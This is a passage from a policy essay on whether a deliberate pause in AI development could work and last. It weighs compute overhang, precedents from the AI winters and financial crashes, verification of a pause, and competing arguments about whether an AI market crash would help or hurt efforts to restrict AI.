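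For the sudden jump after a pause, Belrose assumed that chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years. The same money would then buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one. A short pause now could produce a larger overhang than her figures imply, because sales of AI computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 1.3-fold at her rate. If companies stopped training large models for a year but kept buying chips at the recent pace, their stock of chips would be about two and a half times as big as at the start.

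How much of the delay would remain after the catch-up depends on what else the pause had stopped. Suppose computing power supplies half of AI's progress and new methods the other half, and a one-year pause halts progress from both. If chips keep accumulating during the pause, developers recover the first half almost immediately when it ends, but they still lack a year's worth of new methods, so the lasting delay is six months. If research on methods also continued, the lasting delay could be close to zero, and the postponed progress would arrive rapidly once the pause ended.

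A pause that also restricted chips would avoid much of the risk of a sudden jump in training compute when the pause ended. Lifting the restrictions in stages would also help, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage this, because progress in other countries would put them under pressure to finish quickly. The AI winters offer some reassurance, since training compute grew much faster after 2010 without any sudden jump. But investors at that time had to be persuaded to spend more, while companies coming out of a pause might already have the machines and the customers.

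The claim that a pause would push AI work abroad has the best historical support. Machine translation research continued in Europe and Japan after American agencies stopped paying for it, and South Korean AI research grew during the slump of the late 1980s. Few people thought AI was valuable then, so a pause today should push more work abroad. Past cuts offer less support for the idea that other countries would then overtake the one that paused, since Japan's Fifth Generation project never gave Japan the lead.

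Lifland accepts that a pause in one country cannot last, but proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan answers Belrose's assumption that a pause would be national and inflexible, but it depends on the government judging China's intentions correctly. Amodei prefers to keep training and build up the rules first. Lifland's group thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

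### Could a law outlast a winter?

A legal pause would have one advantage over a funding collapse, which a single optimistic funder can begin to reverse. If a law covered a whole country, investors could not resume the work there until the law was changed. The 1963 treaty has lasted more than sixty years, while even the longest estimates put the AI slump at about twenty-five.

The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 is AI's one earlier experience of a legal restriction, although it governed military funding and not the technology. Congress softened the amendment's wording the following year, but DARPA kept demanding military relevance through the 1970s, partly because its managers had their own reasons to want visible results. Today's companies, by contrast, would have strong reasons to resume their previous practices as soon as a pause ended.

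A law would also have to survive changes of government, and voters would see what they were giving up if foreign companies were selling better products. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also opposes shielding companies from lawsuits because they obeyed the law. Several independent rule-makers could make a slowdown harder to undo, just as several independent funders once made research harder to stop. If Congress repealed its own rule, California's or New York's could remain in place. State rules wouldn't bind other countries, though, and each additional government that can refuse to take part makes the pause weaker.

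Limits on things that are large and slow to build would be easiest to verify. Satellites can find a big data center, and its power supply is hard to hide. A waiting period is much harder to check from outside, because a company can use its newest model for research in the same buildings where it serves customers. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee, as bank regulators sometimes do. Anthropic agreed to such an arrangement in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

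Inspection would also have to expand as training became cheaper. In 2023 Barnett cited an estimate that developers might eventually train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ operations, an amount of computation that cost around $1 million at the time. If so, a ban would eventually have to cover thousands of small companies as well as a few large ones. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Nuclear tests never became cheap enough for thousands of small groups to run them, so the 1963 test ban treaty is an encouraging precedent for a pause of several years but a poor one for a permanent ban.

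## Would a market crash make a deliberate pause easier to win?

A crash would probably help legislators pass rules on how AI companies borrow and report their finances, but it would do much less to help them limit AI development. No past collapse in AI funding led a government to restrict the technology, and laws passed after financial crashes mostly dealt with whatever people blamed for the crash.

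### The case for using a crash

The campaigner Remmelt Ellen argues in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) that a crash would leave AI companies short of money and their executives distracted. Journalists would turn on the companies, and the public would be angry about the waste. For a short time, opponents could win restrictions that the industry would block during a boom. Ellen has suggested limits on computing power and web scraping, worker protections, and product liability.

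The main alternative is to wait for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten governments. Ellen would rather not wait, because nobody knows when one would come, and by then AI would already be capable of doing great harm. Even after an accident, the industry might still find backers for supposedly safer versions, and governments do not always act sensibly after a disaster.

Ellen concedes that a crash would hurt people who warn about very powerful AI, because the public would doubt such AI was possible and ridicule them. He therefore wants a coalition whose complaints do not depend on predictions of very powerful AI, including artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists, some Christian groups and families targeted by deepfakes. Such a coalition takes years to build, so he wants donors to pay for organizers before the crash.

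Ellen also bet on a crash. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025), he would win $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, or lose $5,000. He needed two of three things to happen by the end of 2026: OpenAI's yearly revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter. OpenAI's annualized revenue is now about thirty times its threshold, and Anthropic took in some forty times its threshold in a single quarter, so Ellen has in effect lost. But he had always thought it more likely that investors would withdraw while customers kept paying, and he expected a crash by 2029.

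People who replied to Ellen doubted that a crash would weaken the companies much. OpenAI and Anthropic could cut research quickly and live on revenue from their existing products, and a glut of data centers would lower their costs. Google had plenty of money of its own, and rich backers could rescue the others. Ellen accepted much of this but also worried that, with cheap computing power and less pressure to release products, the remaining researchers might invent more efficient kinds of AI.

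Lobbying is also too cheap for a crash to stop. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, roughly what it plans to spend on capital projects every hour and a half in 2026. Ellen's argument therefore depends on the companies losing influence with politicians, which can happen while they still have plenty of money.

### The case that a crash would backfire

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Bubble Politics*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He expects AI to keep advancing after a bust, because the leading developers are fairly well protected and investors have already committed the money for the next few years of computing power. The danger is that politicians would take falling share prices as proof that AI had been overrated.

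Leicht argues that a bust could start without any bad news about the technology, because investors have bet on futures that cannot all happen. Some have bet that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, and others that every country will have its own data centers. As one outcome becomes more likely, investors in the other will sell. AI companies also depend on governments for permits, favorable copyright rules and large orders. If politicians lost interest, investors would have another reason to sell, and the selling could further reduce politicians' interest.

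Leicht expects four political effects:

- **Experts lose credibility.** They earned it by predicting faster progress than most people expected, and officials keep old memos.
- **Support for AI growth weakens.** Environmentalists, copyright owners and unions would say that the government had fallen for Silicon Valley's promises.
- **Safety policy suffers.** The case for rules against catastrophic risks rests on the same forecasts of rapid progress.
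- **Populism gains.** Politicians could attack AI companies while dismissing serious claims about what AI can do.

Leicht advises people who made bold forecasts to keep quiet after a bust and return when the conversation picks up. Explaining that they had never promised rising share prices would only remind officials of their forecasts. But he allows that a small bust might help in the end, by separating policy from the fortunes of particular products. Some of the greatest risks come from models that companies use only internally.

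Ellen and Leicht give different advice, but both expect warnings about superhuman AI to lose credibility and unions, artists and environmentalists to gain influence. They disagree about whether the restrictions those groups want would make AI safer. A limit on computing power would slow development of the most capable systems no matter who asked for it, but stricter copyright rules or worker protections might barely affect frontier research.

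### What earlier busts produced

After each collapse in AI funding, governments lost interest in the field rather than restricting it. The Mansfield Amendment did restrict military research, but it came before the cuts in Britain and at DARPA. An expert system that cost too much to maintain mainly harmed its owner, who could switch it off, so voters did not need protection from it.

Governments regulated computers while AI funding was low. The US Privacy Act of 1974 controlled the records that federal agencies kept on people. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing judgments of a person's behavior on a computer-generated profile. A 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions made purely by automated processing. These laws are close to restrictions on AI, but legislators were worried about databases that already worked.

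The record also supports Leicht's point about credibility. Lighthill quoted scientists' forecasts of human-level machines as a reason to distrust the field. In the 1970s, though, people mostly used such forecasts to argue for funding AI, so their failure didn't hurt any campaign for limits.

Financial crashes have had different results.

| Crash | Main laws | Time from crash to first law | What they regulated | What already existed |
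|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Securities Act (1933), Securities Exchange Act (1934) | 3 years 7 months | Selling and trading shares | State securities laws, beginning in 1911 |
| 2000, technology shares | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | 2 years 4 months | Company accounts and auditors | A Senate bill drafted before the WorldCom fraud came out |
| 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | 1 year 10 months | Banks, mortgages and derivatives | A 2007 proposal for a consumer finance agency |

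The crashes of 1929 and 2008 hurt ordinary people for long enough that Congress acted. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, thousands of banks had failed, and voters had elected a new president and Congress. Senate hearings led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora showed how respected bankers had sold the public bad investments. Legislators also had proposals ready. Members of Congress had proposed insuring bank deposits about 150 times since 1886 before Congress did so in 1933.

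The laws lasted partly because they created permanent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, and partly because honest companies benefited when investors trusted the market. Even so, Congress removed the barrier between ordinary and investment banks in 1999 and loosened parts of Dodd-Frank in 2018. A limit on training AI models would have less industry support, since it would restrict careful companies as well as careless ones.

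After the technology crash of 2000, Congress regulated accounting rather than the internet. That crash is the closest of the three cases to an AI bust, and it suggests that legislators would look first at AI companies' accounting.

The crisis of 2008 also shows that having a bill ready is not always enough for causes unrelated to the crash. President Obama signed Dodd-Frank on 21 July 2010. The next day Senate leaders gave up on climate legislation, although the House had passed a detailed bill a year earlier. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 71 to 57 percent between April 2008 and October 2009. The recession was probably only part of the reason, because the two parties were also moving apart on the subject. But climate change, like catastrophic AI, is a danger that lies mostly in the future and costs money to prevent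 now.

Car makers are a better precedent for Ellen. In May 2009, when Chrysler was bankrupt and General Motors was about two weeks from bankruptcy, the industry accepted a national standard requiring new vehicles to average 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. The companies wanted one national rule instead of a separate one in California, which had written its own in 2004, and they badly needed the government's help. The standard limited the product itself, although a later administration weakened the standards that followed.

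An AI crash would give the government that kind of leverage only over companies that needed rescuing, which might include OpenAI and the neoclouds but probably not Google or Microsoft.

### Politics during the 2026 sell-off

The fall in AI shares that began in October 2026, which at its worst took more than $2.5 trillion off Nvidia's value, is a small test of both arguments. On 29 October, thirteen House Democrats introduced a resolution on what to do if the boom collapsed. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), the sponsors opposed rescuing insolvent AI companies and wanted federal money to go to workers, pensioners and local services instead. They also called for more transparency and for executives who broke the law to return their gains.

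None of these demands would limit AI development, but the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, still endorsed the resolution. The members compared the boom to the housing bubble and worried about hidden debt. Casar (2026) argues in the resolution that insolvent AI companies should go through ordinary bankruptcy without further concentrating the industry. That might prolong a funding slump, but a bankruptcy court can sell a data center to another developer.

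The resolution would only express the House's opinion, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so members would have to introduce it again. It may still matter, because Democrats won the House on 3 November. In *‘Let Them Fail’*, Manríquez (2026) expects Maxine Waters, who led the resolution with Greg Casar, to chair the committee that oversees banks and financial markets.

President Trump seemed more inclined to invest. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes a report that he had raised the idea of the government buying into Nvidia. He had already talked in June, before the sell-off, of making the public partners in AI companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. A government that owned Nvidia shares would lose money if a pause reduced chip sales. It would also have more say in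 the company's decisions, but that would help only if the government wanted a slowdown.

Anthropic did more than the other companies to support limits while share prices were falling. It delayed a training run, and Amodei proposed legislation. But Amodei had called for a slowdown before the sell-off, and Anthropic had just held its record share offering, so its actions do not fit the idea that companies accept limits when they are weak. Anthropic could better afford a delay than OpenAI, which was short of cash.

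The groups best prepared for a crash had prepared for its financial side. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) warned in March that a fall in AI investment could spread through the economy as the housing crash did. He wanted to prepare policies beforehand because Congress would rush and choose quick fixes over broad reforms. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, he called a crash a significant opportunity to reform the technology industry. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Sherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also urged policymakers to prepare to refuse bailouts. Both wanted to use a crash, as Ellen does, but for different reforms.

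The sell-off is only weak evidence about a real crash. Prices partly recovered within weeks, and the largest companies kept spending. Few voters lost their jobs or homes because of it, and those losses were the main source of pressure on Congress after 1929 and 2008.

### Does public support follow the market?

Americans' unease about AI has not risen and fallen with share prices. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

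| Survey | More concerned than excited | AI market at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 percent | Peak of an investment boom |
| December 2022 | 38 percent | Nvidia's shares down by about half in a year |
| August 2023 | 52 percent | Nvidia's shares rising fast |
| June 2025 | 50 percent | Boom |

Public concern about AI stayed level through the 2022 slump and jumped after ChatGPT made AI familiar. People seem to react to what AI does, although four surveys are not enough to separate that from everything else that changed. In February 2026, months before the sell-off, most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, so support for slowing down did not depend on a crash. It is less certain that this support would survive a crash, because people can keep an opinion while caring more about their jobs. The November votes against data centers do not show whether it would,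 because they were driven by local costs that would exist in any market.

### What would tell the two views apart

Campaigners who began drafting limits after a crash would probably finish too late to benefit from the delay it caused. The fastest of the three financial reforms took 22 months, while a two-year cut in AI spending might delay capabilities by only six to thirteen months. Congress could start from Amodei's proposals and the existing state safety laws, but a bill would still need to define which models it covered and who would enforce it.

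If a frontier AI company sought public money and Congress attached limits on training, as it did with executive pay in the 2008 bank rescue, that would strongly support Ellen's view. If the money came without such conditions, or legislators stopped holding hearings on AI safety, Leicht's view would look better.

If models stopped improving during a crash, officials would have good reason to doubt the warnings, and a pause would be less urgent anyway. If models kept improving, campaigners could point to new dangers while investors were losing money. The autumn of 2026 was closer to the second case. AI shares were still well below their peak when weaknesses that models had found in codes alarmed the National Security Agency.
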